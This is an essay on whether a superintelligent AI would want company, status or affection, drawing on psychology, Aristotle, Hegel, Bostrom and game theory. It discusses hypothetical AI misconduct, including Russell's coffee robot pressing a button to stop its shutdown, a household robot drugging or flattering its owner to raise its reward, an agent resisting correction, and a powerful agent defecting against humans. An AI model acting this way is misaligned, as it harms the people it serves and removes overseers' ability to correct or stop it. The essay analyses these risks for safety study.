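Companionship could become a final goal in the same way. Suppose a firm rewards its companion program for keeping customers talking, because conversation sells subscriptions. The program might come to want conversation for its own sake, and keep wanting it even if the firm made subscriptions free.

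### Selection among many agents

The most common goals in a population of agents can change even if no agent changes its own. Suppose two kinds of agent start with equal resources. One kind reinvests everything and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other spends some of its income on companionship and grows by 9 per cent. The sociable agents have about 29 per cent of all resources after a century and about 1 per cent after five centuries.

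Miller and colleagues describe competitors that deliberately give up their original goals to survive. Selection can have a similar effect on a population whose members cannot rewrite themselves, because agents with less competitive goals own a smaller share of resources each year.

The agents that do best under selection needn't want growth or power for its own sake. An agent that wanted a million friends in ten thousand years could reinvest everything until then, and grow as fast as an agent that cared only about growth. Selection acts on what agents do, so it works against those that spend resources on their goals early. It works against companionship only if companionship uses more resources than it brings in. If sociable agents cooperated so well that they grew by 11 per cent a year while other agents grew more slowly, they would end up with nearly everything.

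A more intelligent agent would be more likely to foresee this, but keeping its own goals wouldn't be enough to prevent it. The agent would have to grow as fast as its competitors, agree with them on limits, or become powerful enough to stop the competition. Even a singleton would have to be careful about making copies of itself. If some copies had slightly different goals and copied themselves faster than the rest, selection would begin again among them.

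## Why humans want status, affection and company

Natural selection shaped people to want a great deal from one another. A man with plenty of money and free time can be miserable because his colleagues ignore him or his daughter never rings. Wants like his are social goals, meaning goals that are about other minds. Knowing how humans came to have such goals helps us judge whether a superintelligent agent would have them too.

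### What people want from one another

Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, define status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference a person gets from others. People give it to someone who seems able and willing to help them with their own goals. Because they judge by appearances, a confident but incompetent person can also have high status.

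Dominance means getting one's way by frightening people. A surgeon has status if junior doctors follow her suggestions because they admire her, and dominance if they follow them because she humiliates anyone who argues.

Affection is fondness for a particular person, and it doesn't require respect for their abilities. You can love a brother whose advice you would never take. Someone who wants recognition wants others to acknowledge what they are or have done, as a translator does when she asks for her name on the cover.

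Baumeister and Leary (1995) say in *The Need to Belong* that people need frequent, pleasant contact with a few others, in lasting relationships where each cares how the other is doing. This need is close to a need for companionship. It requires both the contact and the relationship, so meeting a friendly new stranger every evening doesn't satisfy it, and neither does having a devoted sister who never visits.

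People can want each of these as a means or as an end.

| Goal | Wanted as a means | Wanted as an end |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | It gets obedience from people who would otherwise refuse | Some people enjoy making others submit |
| Status | It brings influence, privileges and help | Losing respect hurts even if nothing else changes |
| Affection | People look after those they are fond of | Most people want someone to love them, whatever else they have |
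| Recognition | It can lead to payment or promotion | Some people want credit for work that others will discover only after their death |
| Companionship | Friends share work and give care in illness | Loneliness hurts even people who need no help |

Ruth would have wanted her friends even if they had been of no other use to her. Most people would probably say that they also want status, affection and recognition for their own sake. It is less clear that people want dominance in this way. Anderson and colleagues remark that few scholars, if any, have proposed a basic human need to gain influence through fear. Some bullies clearly enjoy dominance, but many managers who shout at their staff would be just as happy if the staff did as they were asked without being shouted at.

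### Drives with their own machinery

An early human competing alone against a group of five for a carcass would usually have gone hungry. Baumeister and Leary use this kind of competition, along with group hunting and help with raising children, to explain why natural selection would favour a desire for lasting relationships. Children who hated being left alone would have stayed near adults who fed and protected them. Neither the children nor the adults had to understand these benefits, as long as being alone felt bad and company felt good.

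Baumeister and Leary expect companionship to work somewhat like an appetite if it is a basic need. People with enough friends should put less effort into finding new ones, and a new friend should eventually make up for a lost one. People without close relationships should suffer more than passing unhappiness. The theory would be false, they say, if many people lived happy, healthy lives in isolation. They found in their review that people who lack close relationships tend to have worse health, but we can't tell from that alone which came first, since illness also makes it harder to keep friends.

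Experimenters can establish the order of events by isolating people on purpose. Tomova, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Acute social isolation evokes midbrain craving responses similar to hunger*, had 40 participants go without either food or company for ten hours, then scanned their brains. After isolation, people felt lonely and craved company. Regions of the midbrain responded to social cues much as they did to food cues after fasting, and responded more strongly in people who reported more craving. A separate experiment, *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation*, found that the desire for contact grew with each hour alone. Isolation didn't increase hunger, nor did fasting increase loneliness. The effect of fasting on hunger was almost twice as large as the effect of isolation on loneliness.

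Research on mice has found some of the cells involved. Liu, Rahman and colleagues separated adult female mice from the sisters they lived with (*A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, 2025). The longer the separation, up to five days, the more time the mice spent interacting when they met again. An hour together satisfied the need built up over five days. All six strains tested did this, some much more strongly than others, which suggests that genes affect how much a mouse minds being alone.

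Liu and colleagues then found two groups of neurons in the hypothalamus, a brain region that also helps to control hunger and thirst. One group was active while a mouse was alone and fell quiet when company arrived. The other became active when the mouse was reunited with company. When the researchers used light to switch on the first group in mice that already had company, those mice sought more contact. Mice also avoided a chamber where these neurons were switched on, so the activity is apparently unpleasant. Switching the neurons off made isolated mice less eager for company. *Dorsal Raphe Dopamine Neurons Represent the Experience of Social Isolation* describes cells in another part of the mouse brain that also increase the preference for company when light activates them.

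A mouse wants more company when its isolation neurons are switched on, even though it has as much company as before and has learned nothing new about the benefits. The mechanism that produces this want does not depend on calculating what company is good for. A machine could understand the mechanism perfectly without having it.

The comparison with hunger has limits, even in humans. The review *Neurobiology of Loneliness, Isolation, and Loss* reports that ten hours of isolation produced less craving in people who were already chronically lonely. A later review, *Hormonal and Behavioral Consequences of Social Isolation and Loneliness*, reports that chronic loneliness can make people worse at approaching others, though they presumably still need company.

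The case for status as an evolved drive is less direct. Anderson and colleagues reviewed studies of people who differed in culture, age and personality, and concluded that well-being, self-esteem and health all appear to depend on how much respect people get. But several well-known lists of basic human motives leave status out, and neither wealth nor power predicts happiness very well. Anderson and colleagues reply that wealth and power are different from status. A supervisor who got his job through an uncle has power over his staff, but they may not respect him.

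Being respected plausibly helped our ancestors survive and have children, and granting respect may have helped too. Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2022) mention the idea that people who deferred to the most able members of a group could learn from them. This would explain why human rank depends on reputation as well as intimidation.

Anderson and colleagues also give a reason, independent of evolution, to expect people to want status. Status differences seem to emerge wherever people live together, and people with high status get more say in decisions and better access to whatever is scarce. Someone could learn that respect brings these benefits and then come to want it for its own sake, as Mill's miser does with money. A machine trained among people might come to want status in the same way, though the desire would come from its training rather than its intelligence.

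### Whether the urge to dominate comes with intelligence

Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, and they live largely alone. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the Facebook AI researcher Yann LeCun use them to argue that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to rule others. Female orangutans don't seek dominance, though males sometimes fight over females. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear ranking, while males live in looser groups and fight often. Male and female elephants presumably don't differ much in intelligence, so Zador and LeCun suggest that testosterone explains the fighting.

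One intelligent, solitary species, such as the orangutan, is enough to show that considerable intelligence, at least by animal standards, can exist without much need for company. However, even orangutans start life with a mother, and the source for this example is a short passage in an opinion piece.

Zador and LeCun think people fear a machine takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. The two seem to belong together because our ancestors were often violent primates, and intelligence helped them win rank. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve such a drive. The essay *the selfish machine* describes a comparison with gorillas, which are stronger than humans but live at our mercy because we are more intelligent, so we might one day live at the mercy of a more intelligent AI. Zador and LeCun's argument is meant to answer this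 comparison, since natural selection shaped both humans and gorillas but hasn't shaped AI in the same way.

The psychologist Steven Pinker had already made a similar complaint in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015). He accuses people who predict an AI takeover of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He finds it telling that they don't consider an AI that develops along female lines, able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate anyone.

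The people this is meant to refute agree with much of it. Pinker's remark that being smart is not the same as wanting something is close to the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence*, in a line Bruiger quotes, that there is no reason to expect a generic AI to be motivated by love, hate or pride.

Pinker and Bostrom disagree about what a machine without the human desires for status, affection and company would do. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker says that natural selection bundled human reasoning with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources. But a machine could want to amass resources without any sense of rivalry if Bostrom is right that resources help with almost any project.

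*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a 2019 Facebook exchange in which LeCun and Zador argued about this with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell described a robot that gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 1 per cent chance that the human will switch the robot off before it fetches the coffee, leaving the human alone is worth 0.99 and pressing the button is worth 1, so the robot's best policy is to press it. Russell pointed out that the robot needs no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct to reach this result.

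Zador objected that killing people is risky, because others might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. If retaliation would stop the coffee with probability r, pressing the button is worth only 1 − r, and the robot should press it only if r is below 1 per cent. Zador added that a robot too powerful to fear retaliation could protect itself more gently, such as by putting a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that he was discussing the problem exactly as he had defined it, and that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

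LeCun said he understood Russell's argument but thought it applied only in a fantasy world where people able to build superintelligent machines would be foolish enough to give them goals without safeguards. He compared Russell's concern to worrying about cars without brakes. He added that the robot would have no reason to stay on once it had delivered the coffee. Russell replied that people already give powerful systems the wrong goals, citing LeCun's own remark that Facebook used to maximise clicks and had stopped.

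Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher, thought the dispute was mainly about whether people could give machines the right goals. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, but that Russell was not.

In the same exchange, LeCun argued that instrumental goals are much weaker drives than built-in ones. If they weren't, he said, solitary animals such as orangutans would try to dominate each other. But an orangutan may have little to gain from ruling others, and it probably couldn't plan to do so anyway. Its behaviour is therefore weak evidence about an agent that can see what power would be good for and work out how to get it.

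In *review of debate on instrumental convergence*, Turner warns that the debate may confuse newcomers. He says both sides should have been discussing how likely it is that seeking power is the best policy, or that a machine learns to seek power. Russell's example proves that seeking power can be the best policy in one small environment. The theorems of Turner and colleagues and the objections of Gallow and Thorstad are more useful for judging how often it would be the best policy.

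Pinker, Zador and LeCun are probably right that a machine wouldn't want to dominate people as an end in itself unless something in how it was made gave it that goal. A machine without that goal would behave somewhat differently from a tyrant, who wants obedient subjects and would be unhappy without them. Russell's robot could achieve its goal just as well if the human were away.

### Understanding people without caring about them

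Bostrom says that an intelligent alien from a social species might be loyal to its group, resent free-riders and perhaps care about its reputation, but that an artificial mind need not care about any of these things for their own sake, "not even to the slightest degree."

A machine could understand people extremely well and feel nothing for them, though in humans the two often go together. Yudkowsky offers an explanation for this link in *Sympathetic Minds*. He thinks a brain is far too complicated for a person to predict by building a theory of it from scratch, as one might with a car. But people have a very similar brain of their own, so they can put it into a similar state and see what it does. He calls this empathy.

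He uses "sympathy" for a further response, smiling because another person smiles and hurting because they hurt. He suggests it may have begun with care for children and siblings and then spread to allies, because the most formidable human is often the one with the most friends. Evolution could have given people a separate urge for each kind of favour, as it gave vampire bats a system for sharing blood. But someone who winces when her friends wince will avoid hurting them even in new situations.

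A machine wouldn't have to predict people in this way. It could run a model of a person as a separate program and keep the results apart from its own goals. Yudkowsky imagines a paperclip maximiser that still depends on humans. It would work out which actions made them friendly and might display a smile if that helped, but it would treat them as we treat a machine with levers. Agents like this could trade with us and keep treaties for fear of reprisal, but they would never be our friends and wouldn't feel that they were missing anything.

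Yudkowsky's evolutionary story is speculative, and his argument about machines shows only that a machine could understand people without sympathizing with them. A particular machine might still use the same internal parts to represent its own situation and people's situations, especially if it had learned to reason by imitating human writing.

Some people think sympathy would then arise by default. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* defends a version of this view. Steven Byrnes, who writes about AI safety, sets out the reasoning in *Against empathy-by-default*. We tend to have similar feelings about similar situations, and my being happy is somewhat like someone else being happy. So if I find my own happiness motivating, I will tend to find theirs motivating too.

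Byrnes replies that the two situations aren't very similar, and that brains can easily attach different feelings to situations that have something in common. This seems right. A hungry man watching a stranger eat soup recognises what the stranger is doing and may imagine the taste, but he doesn't feel fed and often feels worse.

### Building a social goal on purpose

If Byrnes is right, engineers who want a machine to care about people will have to arrange it themselves. One way is to put other people's feelings into the reward function. Suppose a household robot gets a reward of

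T + w × H

where T measures how much housework it does, H is its estimate of its owner's happiness, and w is the weight that her happiness gets. One evening she comes home upset. The robot can go on vacuuming, stop and listen to her, or slip something into her tea that leaves her blissful for hours.

| What the robot does | T | H | Reward if w = 0 | Reward if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes on vacuuming | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
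| Stops and listens | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Drugs her tea, then vacuums | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

If the robot gives her happiness no weight, it ignores her. With a weight of 1, listening to her scores higher than vacuuming, but drugging her scores highest. Changing the weight doesn't help, because drugging her always scores higher than listening.

Engineers could forbid drugs, but the robot might then find that flattery worked nearly as well. In the Facebook exchange, Russell similarly warned that a system trained by reinforcement learning on a fixed goal will learn to manipulate the people it deals with. He prefers machines that are unsure what people value and avoid interfering with things whose value is unclear. LeCun is more optimistic. He expects part of a machine's goal to be trainable, so its handlers could correct the machine by interacting with it, much as parents educate a child.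 This would work only as long as the machine let them, and a realistic agent with the wrong goal would have a reason to resist.

The robot's reward function also gives it no desire for its owner's company. The robot would get the same reward if her sister came round and cheered her up instead. Engineers could make it want company by imitating the mice, with a penalty that grew while the robot was alone and shrank when someone was with it. The robot would then want its owner to come home, but it would also have a reason to stop her leaving, for example by hiding her car keys.

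Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed in 2025 that developers give AI something like maternal instincts. The idea is appealing because a mother is far more capable than her baby and still arranges much of her life around its needs. A good mother also wants her child to do well even if the child has to move away, so her love differs from a need for company.

Nobody knows how to write down what a mother wants for her child. According to Yudkowsky, evolution didn't encode this either. Instead, parents evolved to share their children's feelings, which worked because what a child wanted usually had something to do with its survival. A machine that only wanted to see people content could end up drugging them.

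Human love is also selective. Yudkowsky points out that people can kill their enemies without a qualm, and "Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models" concedes that empathy hasn't prevented wars or terrible cruelty. A mother may do things for her own child that are very bad for other people's children. If a company built a machine with maternal feelings towards its customers, the machine might be dangerous to everyone else.

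Sparrow's objection would apply even to a machine that loved all of us equally, because we would depend on its continued goodwill. Children at least grow up and can eventually overrule their parents.

A superintelligent agent that neither inherited a social goal nor got one from its designers could still want good relations with others because they were useful. If it relied on humans for electricity and spare parts, it would have reason to look competent and helpful, which is how people earn status among themselves. It might also guard its reputation carefully. But once it could produce both itself, it would have no reason to maintain good relations with humans.

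## Whether companionship and status make sense for a mind without equals

Suppose engineers copy the brain of Ines, a concert violinist, and enhance the copy until it is superintelligent. Ines wanted to be the best player of her generation and to be praised by musicians she admired. She also wanted friends, and she loved her young daughter. The copy has all these wants as final goals, so it keeps them even when it no longer needs anyone's help. But nobody on Earth comes close to its ability, and each want requires something different from other people.

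### Being first, and having someone notice

Being the best violinist is a positional good, which a person can have only relative to others. Better instruments can make every player in an orchestra sound better, but one player can rise in the ranking only if another falls.

The copy easily outplays everyone. If Ines wanted only to be in first place, that desire is satisfied and no longer motivates the copy. If she wanted to beat people who might have beaten her, the copy can't satisfy that desire, because nobody can beat the copy. Similarly, an adult who outruns a class of toddlers has come first but probably takes little pride in it.

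Rank alone doesn't give a mind status, because status has to come from others. Humans could give the copy plenty of it, and that would satisfy some characters. Aristotle remarks in the *Eudemian Ethics* (2011 translation) that ambitious people often prefer a flatterer to a friend, because the flatterer makes them feel both loved and superior. If Ines was like that, the copy could be happy with an audience that knew nothing about music.

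Status depends on voluntary deference, however, and people have good reason to applaud out of fear when a performer could do whatever it liked with them. The copy predicts people so well that it could presumably tell which of them were only frightened, but knowing this wouldn't make them admire it.

### Praise from someone who counts

The praise Ines valued most came from musicians she admired. In *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807), the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel explained why recognition depends on who gives it. He imagines two self-aware beings who meet as strangers. Each is privately certain of its own worth and wants the other to confirm it. Neither can get this confirmation alone, because each has to treat the other as it wants to be treated. So they fight, and each risks its life to show that it values something more than staying alive. If one dies, the survivor has nobody to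 recognise it. If one gives in, it becomes a servant and the other becomes its master.

The master wins the servant's acknowledgement and labour, but the acknowledgement doesn't confirm much because the master looks down on the servant as a dependent creature. Hegel calls this recognition "one-sided and unequal". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the servant doesn't count as an autonomous and competent judge. Scholars disagree about whether Hegel had two people in mind. According to the Cambridge Blog, some think the master and servant stand for pure reason and the lower faculties within a single mind. The argument about two people is worth considering even if Hegel didn't intend it.

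A judge may be competent or autonomous without being both. A critic on Ines's payroll may have an excellent ear, but her reviews are worthless because she could lose her job for writing a negative one. A passer-by can say what he likes but may not know good playing from bad. The copy could make its critics more autonomous by promising never to reward or punish anyone for a review, although they would have to trust it to keep the promise. It would find it harder to make them competent.

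Still, judging is often easier than doing. Many critics couldn't play the concertos they review. A child who can't find the two prime factors of 8,051 can check that 83 × 97 is the right answer. Humans could give a superintelligent agent competent recognition for a proof they could follow line by line or a medicine that cured them, but not for music whose structure no human could hear. If the copy wanted recognition from humans badly enough, it would have a reason to keep doing work they could judge, even if it was capable of better.

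Hegel thinks that the servant, unlike the master, comes to see his own mind in the lasting things he shapes. A solitary agent might learn what it was capable of in the same way, though Hegel adds that the servant must also have obeyed a master and feared for his life. Knowing its own abilities wouldn't necessarily stop the agent from wanting recognition, since a violinist can know from her recordings that she plays well and still want somebody else to say so.

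### Whether the self-sufficient need friends

Aristotle holds that people become friends because they are useful to each other, enjoy each other's company, or admire each other's character. The copy has no need of useful friends. Aristotle also asks whether someone who already has everything needs friends, which is close to asking whether the copy would need friends of the other two kinds.

In the *Eudemian Ethics*, Aristotle first considers an argument that self-sufficient people don't need friends. A god lacks nothing, so he doesn't need a friend and won't have one. The happiest human is the one most like a god, and should therefore have very few friends. But Aristotle also observes that people who lack nothing still look for others to share their enjoyment. He concludes that the comparison with a god is misleading. His god is too great to think of anything except himself, and if good people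 had to resemble the god in every way, they would have to stop thinking about the world. Human well-being involves something outside the person, whereas the god is his own well-being.

This reply depends on the difference between getting what one wants without help and wanting nothing outside oneself. Superintelligence could let an agent meet its goals without help, but it wouldn't stop the agent from wanting things outside itself. An agent that can generate its own electricity may still want a friend. In this respect, a machine that wants only to calculate digits of pi is more like Aristotle's god than the copy of Ines is, even if the copy is much more powerful.

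Aristotle also argues in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that nobody would choose to have the whole world if they had to be alone, since humans are by nature creatures that live with others. That may apply to a copy of a human, but we can't infer anything from it about a machine that engineers designed from scratch. He also says that it is hard to keep active on one's own, and that we can observe other people's actions better than our own. But a program needn't lose heart when it works alone, and one with complete records of its own processing might observe itself better than it could observe anyone else.

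His most elaborate argument could apply to other kinds of mind. For creatures like us, living consists of perceiving and thinking. Life is good for a good person, and being aware of having something good is pleasant. A friend is another self, so being aware of the friend's life is almost as pleasant. One becomes aware of it by sharing conversation and thought, which is why people who live together do more than graze side by side like cattle. The argument doesn't require the person to be weak or in need, but it does require another self, and the copy doesn't have one if nobody is sufficiently like it.

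The *Nicomachean Ethics* also says that a wise person who lives for contemplation needs other people less than someone whose life consists of practical virtue. *Aristotle on Self-Knowledge and Friendship* argues that even friends who contemplate together are imitating a god's self-contained thought. It finds no evidence that Aristotle thought friendship was independent of human failings, and concludes that people with the most excellent contemplative lives would need friends less. If so, Aristotle might have expected a superintelligent agent devoted to contemplation to need them even less.

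Another difficulty is that almost all the teaching between a superintelligent agent and a human would go one way. Aristotle points out that one friend can teach another only what the other doesn't already know, while friendship requires them to be equals. But people don't talk to their friends mainly to be taught. The copy might understand physics far better than Ines's old friends and still not know what happened at their rehearsal.

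Many parents and dog owners would say that companionship doesn't require equals, though Aristotle says that only equals are really friends, and that it would be absurd for a man to be a friend of a child, even if they love each other. A dog seems able to meet much of the need for company that Baumeister and Leary describe. The neurons that make an isolated mouse seek company presumably work the same way however intelligent the newcomer is. If the copy inherited loneliness of this kind, human company might relieve it.

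Differences in speed might be a greater obstacle to companionship than differences in intelligence. If the copy thought a million times as fast as a human, a friend's two-second pause would seem to last 23 days. It could run a slower version of itself for conversation.

### Affection without an equal

Becoming superintelligent needn't interfere with the copy's love for Ines's daughter, since loving someone doesn't require her to be an equal, or even to love in return. Aristotle says that friendship consists in loving more than in being loved. His evidence is that mothers who give up a child for adoption would rather know the child than have the child know them. We also praise people who go on loving the dead. Love doesn't require company either. Aristotle thinks the mother of Heracles would rather have had him become a god and leave her than stay with her as another man's slave.

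A powerful agent would have more opportunity than most to act on its affection. Book 8 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* reports the common opinion that rulers and the rich need friends most of all, because prosperity is of little use without somebody to share it with. An agent that controlled a planet could give a great deal to billions of people.

Aristotle says it is right for the superior partner to love less than the other, or not at all, and that people may criticise the superior for loving someone unworthy. This is a view about what is proper, so it doesn't imply that a superior can't love an inferior.

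The copy might also want someone to love it. Whether that someone depends on it matters less for love than for recognition. A baby depends completely on its mother and knows too few other people to judge how good a mother she is, but this doesn't make her value its affection any less.

### Three ways to make an equal

If the copy still wanted a companion of its own ability, it might try to make one. The easiest way would be to copy itself again. Immediately after copying, the two would have the same memories, opinions and jokes. If they also received the same inputs and neither behaved randomly, each would know exactly what the other was about to say.

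Aristotle writes that loving and being loved require two separate partners, and calls a friend "a separate self". The new copy and the original are separate in that either could be switched off while the other kept running, but they don't yet differ in what they know or want. They would come to differ with time, for example if one spent a year on Neptune and came back with things to tell the other. But if they pooled everything they had learned, they might become less like two persons than like part of what Bostrom calls a "functional soup".

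A new copy would also be a poor source of recognition, even though it would be highly competent. Suppose that half of the pieces the original composes are good, and that it judges both good and bad ones correctly 80 per cent of the time. If it likes a piece, there is an 80 per cent chance that the piece is good. If an equally reliable judge who makes independent mistakes likes the piece too, the chance rises to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 94 per cent. A copy that makes the same mistakes will always agree, so its approval leaves the chance at 80 per cent. Its praise would add information only if it had become different enough to disagree sometimes, and it might then also disagree about which of them should be in charge.

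The agent could instead design a companion who was certain to love it. Whether this would satisfy the agent depends on whether it wants the affection to be freely given. Bostrom, in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), describes parents who hope that their child will take over the family farm. They could legally inject the child with a serum that would guarantee this choice. They might refuse out of respect for the child's autonomy, while still hoping that the child chooses the farm.

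It is harder than it seems to say what the serum would spoil, because all affection has causes. Parents deliberately bring up their children to be loving, and natural selection made babies fond of whoever looks after them, yet most people don't think this makes the affection worthless. One difference is that ordinary affection depends partly on how people behave. A child may stop loving a cruel parent, but a companion with guaranteed affection would love the agent however the agent behaved. The agent could correct this by designing a companion who would leave if treated badly.

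A problem remains if the agent can predict how a companion it designs will turn out. Suppose the agent considers a thousand possible characters, foresees that one of them would become devoted to it, and builds that one for this reason. The companion's devotion would be a response to how the agent treated it, but the agent would still have chosen that outcome in advance.

The agent could avoid arranging a companion's affection by choosing its character at random, without predicting whether that character would like the agent. If three characters in ten would come to like the agent, ten attempts would produce about three friends and seven others who were indifferent or worse. The agent couldn't then delete the seven, because that would also select for affection. To receive affection it hadn't arranged, it would have to create beings who might dislike it and not interfere with them.

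A companion made to order is better suited to receiving this kind of love than to giving it. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that craftsmen love their work more than it would love them if it came to life, and that this is especially true of poets. But in the *Eudemian Ethics* he says that a craftsman has no partnership with his tools, because a tool exists entirely for his sake. If the agent built the companion only to relieve its own loneliness, the companion would be close to a tool.

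Finally, the agent could raise existing people to its own level of intelligence. They would already have their own memories, tastes and grudges, so they would be separate selves from the start, and their praise would come from competent, independent judgment. However, they might not choose the agent's company, and they would be able to oppose it.

Suppose the agent values its prospects alone at 0.95, with one friendly equal at 0.99, and with a hostile equal at 0.5. If q is the chance of hostility, raising someone to its level is worth

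0.99(1 − q) + 0.5q = 0.99 − 0.49q

This is more than 0.95 only if q is below about 8 per cent. An agent that suffered more from loneliness would accept a greater risk. If its prospects when alone were worth only 0.7, it should go ahead if q is below about 59 per cent.

### Company as a means

An agent that doesn't want company for its own sake may still want partners. Game theorists use a repeated game to study when partners can trust each other. Two players meet many times, and each time they either cooperate or cheat. Each gets R, the reward, if both cooperate, and P, the punishment, if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets T, the temptation.

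Suppose each player cooperates until the other cheats, and then cheats forever. With a discount factor δ, which also covers the chance that the two won't meet again, permanent cooperation is worth R/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth T at once and P at every later meeting, or T + δP/(1 − δ) in total. Cooperation is at least as good if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

If T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1, the discount factor has to be at least 0.5. A player with a discount factor of 0.6 gets 7.5 from cooperating and 6.5 from cheating, so it cooperates. With a discount factor of 0.4, it gets 5 from cooperating and about 5.7 from cheating.

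These payoffs suit two players of similar strength, who both lose a lot if they fall out. A much stronger player might get 100 by attacking without warning, 60 by cooperating, and 95 from a lasting conflict, because it would win nearly every round. The formula then gives a minimum discount factor of 40/5 = 8, which is impossible because a discount factor can't exceed 1. However patient the stronger player is, it has no reason to cooperate, because it prefers even permanent conflict to cooperation.

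| Situation of the stronger player | T | R | P | Lowest discount factor for cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its partner is about as strong | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Its partner is far weaker | 100 | 60 | 95 | None |
| Its partner is weaker but can do serious damage | 100 | 60 | 50 | 0.8 |
| Its partner is far weaker, but it values the partner's company at 36 a round | 100 | 96 | 95 | 0.8 |

Humans could therefore try to keep a stronger agent's cooperation by increasing what it would lose in a conflict. They could also offer it more, but in the second row an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would need at least 95.5 a round. In the last row the agent gets no more goods or services from humans than in the second, but it enjoys their company and would lose that company by attacking them. A final goal of companionship can thus support cooperation when humans' usefulness no longer does. The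 goal would have to be willing company, since an agent that only wanted people nearby could lock them up.

The model keeps the payoffs fixed, but an agent's payoffs may change as it becomes more powerful. If the agent expects to move from the first row to the second in ten years, it has reason to cooperate now and stop later. Partners who foresee this might demand, while they still have something to bargain with, that the agent change its goals.

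### Whether such a mind would ever be alone

A singleton, which has no rival able to oppose it, is the extreme case of the agent in the second row. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form one.

A singleton could have plenty of company. As Bostrom uses the word, a democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a set of cultures that had all come to accept the same values. Even a superintelligent machine that ruled alone could contain a huge variety of independent agents with their own aims, and rarely be noticed. It might increase that variety if this helped it achieve its goals. A singleton that wanted new ideas could therefore have a reason to keep other minds around, even though it didn't depend on them for protection or supplies.

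A singleton has no equal within reach, almost by definition. If an independent alien civilisation could reach Earth, the agent here wouldn't be a singleton. Bostrom allows that many singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect one another, but then they couldn't communicate either.

In the 2024 draft that describes the farmer's child, Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent agent might still have reason to take such distant minds into account. He argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more very powerful beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. They might be distant civilisations in an infinite universe, the makers of a simulation we live in, or gods. His argument doesn't depend on aliens in the observable universe, which he thinks may well contain none.

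Members of the host who could never communicate might still coordinate by predicting one another. Suppose one member cares about what happens in our region, and will help with something our agent cares about elsewhere only if it predicts that our agent will treat weaker beings well. Our agent can work this out without receiving a message, which gives it a reason to treat those beings well. If enough members reason like this, they may arrive at shared norms. Bostrom thinks a superintelligent agent would be better than we are at discovering these norms, and that a cooperative newcomer could be a valuable trading partner for the others.

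The possibility of a host could change the result of the repeated game. Suppose the much stronger player thinks there is a chance h that a still stronger host will take away everything it gains from a lasting conflict. If the player is so patient that the first round hardly matters, it compares 60 a round from cooperation with an expected 95(1 − h) from conflict. It should cooperate if h is above about 37 per cent. That is a high probability to give to an unseen host, though the threshold would be lower if the punishment were worse than losing the gains.

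*What can we say about the cosmic host* argues that Bostrom's proposal needs better grounding for its assumptions about what superintelligent agents would want, whether aliens would be rational and inclined to expand, and whether such different minds would come to think alike. The orthogonality thesis is a reason to doubt the last assumption, at least if thinking alike includes wanting the same things.

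Even if the host exists, it would satisfy some of the copy's social goals better than others. The copy might have a rank in it, since Bostrom considers schemes that would give more votes to older or more powerful civilisations. The host would also include competent and independent judges of the copy's music. But if they were out of contact, the copy would have to infer their opinions, and in an infinite universe it could infer almost any opinion it liked, because some minds of its own ability would love its playing and others would hate it.

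## What fiction has imagined

Unlike the copy of Ines, which could build itself a companion, the creature in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein; Or, The Modern Prometheus* (1818) doesn't know how, so he demands one from his maker. Writers have since imagined what an artificial mind would want and how its wants would change as it grew. Each of their plots depends on a premise about minds, which we can examine as we would one of Bostrom's, whether or not the author believed it.

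### Wants that come from people

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, Victor Frankenstein makes a huge creature from pieces of dead bodies and runs away as soon as it wakes. The creature hides beside a cottage and learns human speech and manners by watching the family inside. It then finds a bag of books that includes *Paradise Lost*, Milton's poem about the fall of man.

At first the creature wants the family to be his friends. He visits the blind father alone and gets a kind hearing, but the younger people come home and the son beats him. Next he seizes a small boy, hoping to bring up a friend too young to be prejudiced. The boy turns out to be Victor's brother, and the creature kills him. When both attempts have failed, he asks Victor to make a female of his own kind, as ugly as he is, and promises to take her to the wilds of South America. Victor agrees but later destroys her half-finished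 body, and from then on the creature lives for revenge.

The novel's premise is that a mind formed by watching affectionate people and reading their books will want affection, and will turn cruel if it gets none. By the standard used for the Bing chatbot, this is an inherited goal. But the novel gives less support than it seems to for the idea that an artificial mind needs its own kind. A companion like himself was the creature's third choice. He didn't find the cottagers dull and would have been happy with them, but his face kept them apart.

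Victor worries that the female might refuse to keep a promise the creature made before she existed. She might also hate the creature, or leave him for a better-looking human, and he would be alone again and angrier. Ines's copy would run the same risks if it made a companion without fixing the companion's affection in advance.

In the Culture novels of the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks, artificial minds have everything they need and keep human company anyway. The Culture is an interstellar society without scarcity, where hyperintelligent Minds run the ships and look after citizens who can do hardly anything for them in return. Banks explains this by saying that a Mind's makers give it some of their civilisation's outlook. A mind built without any such bias "Sublimes" at once, leaving the material universe for another kind of existence.

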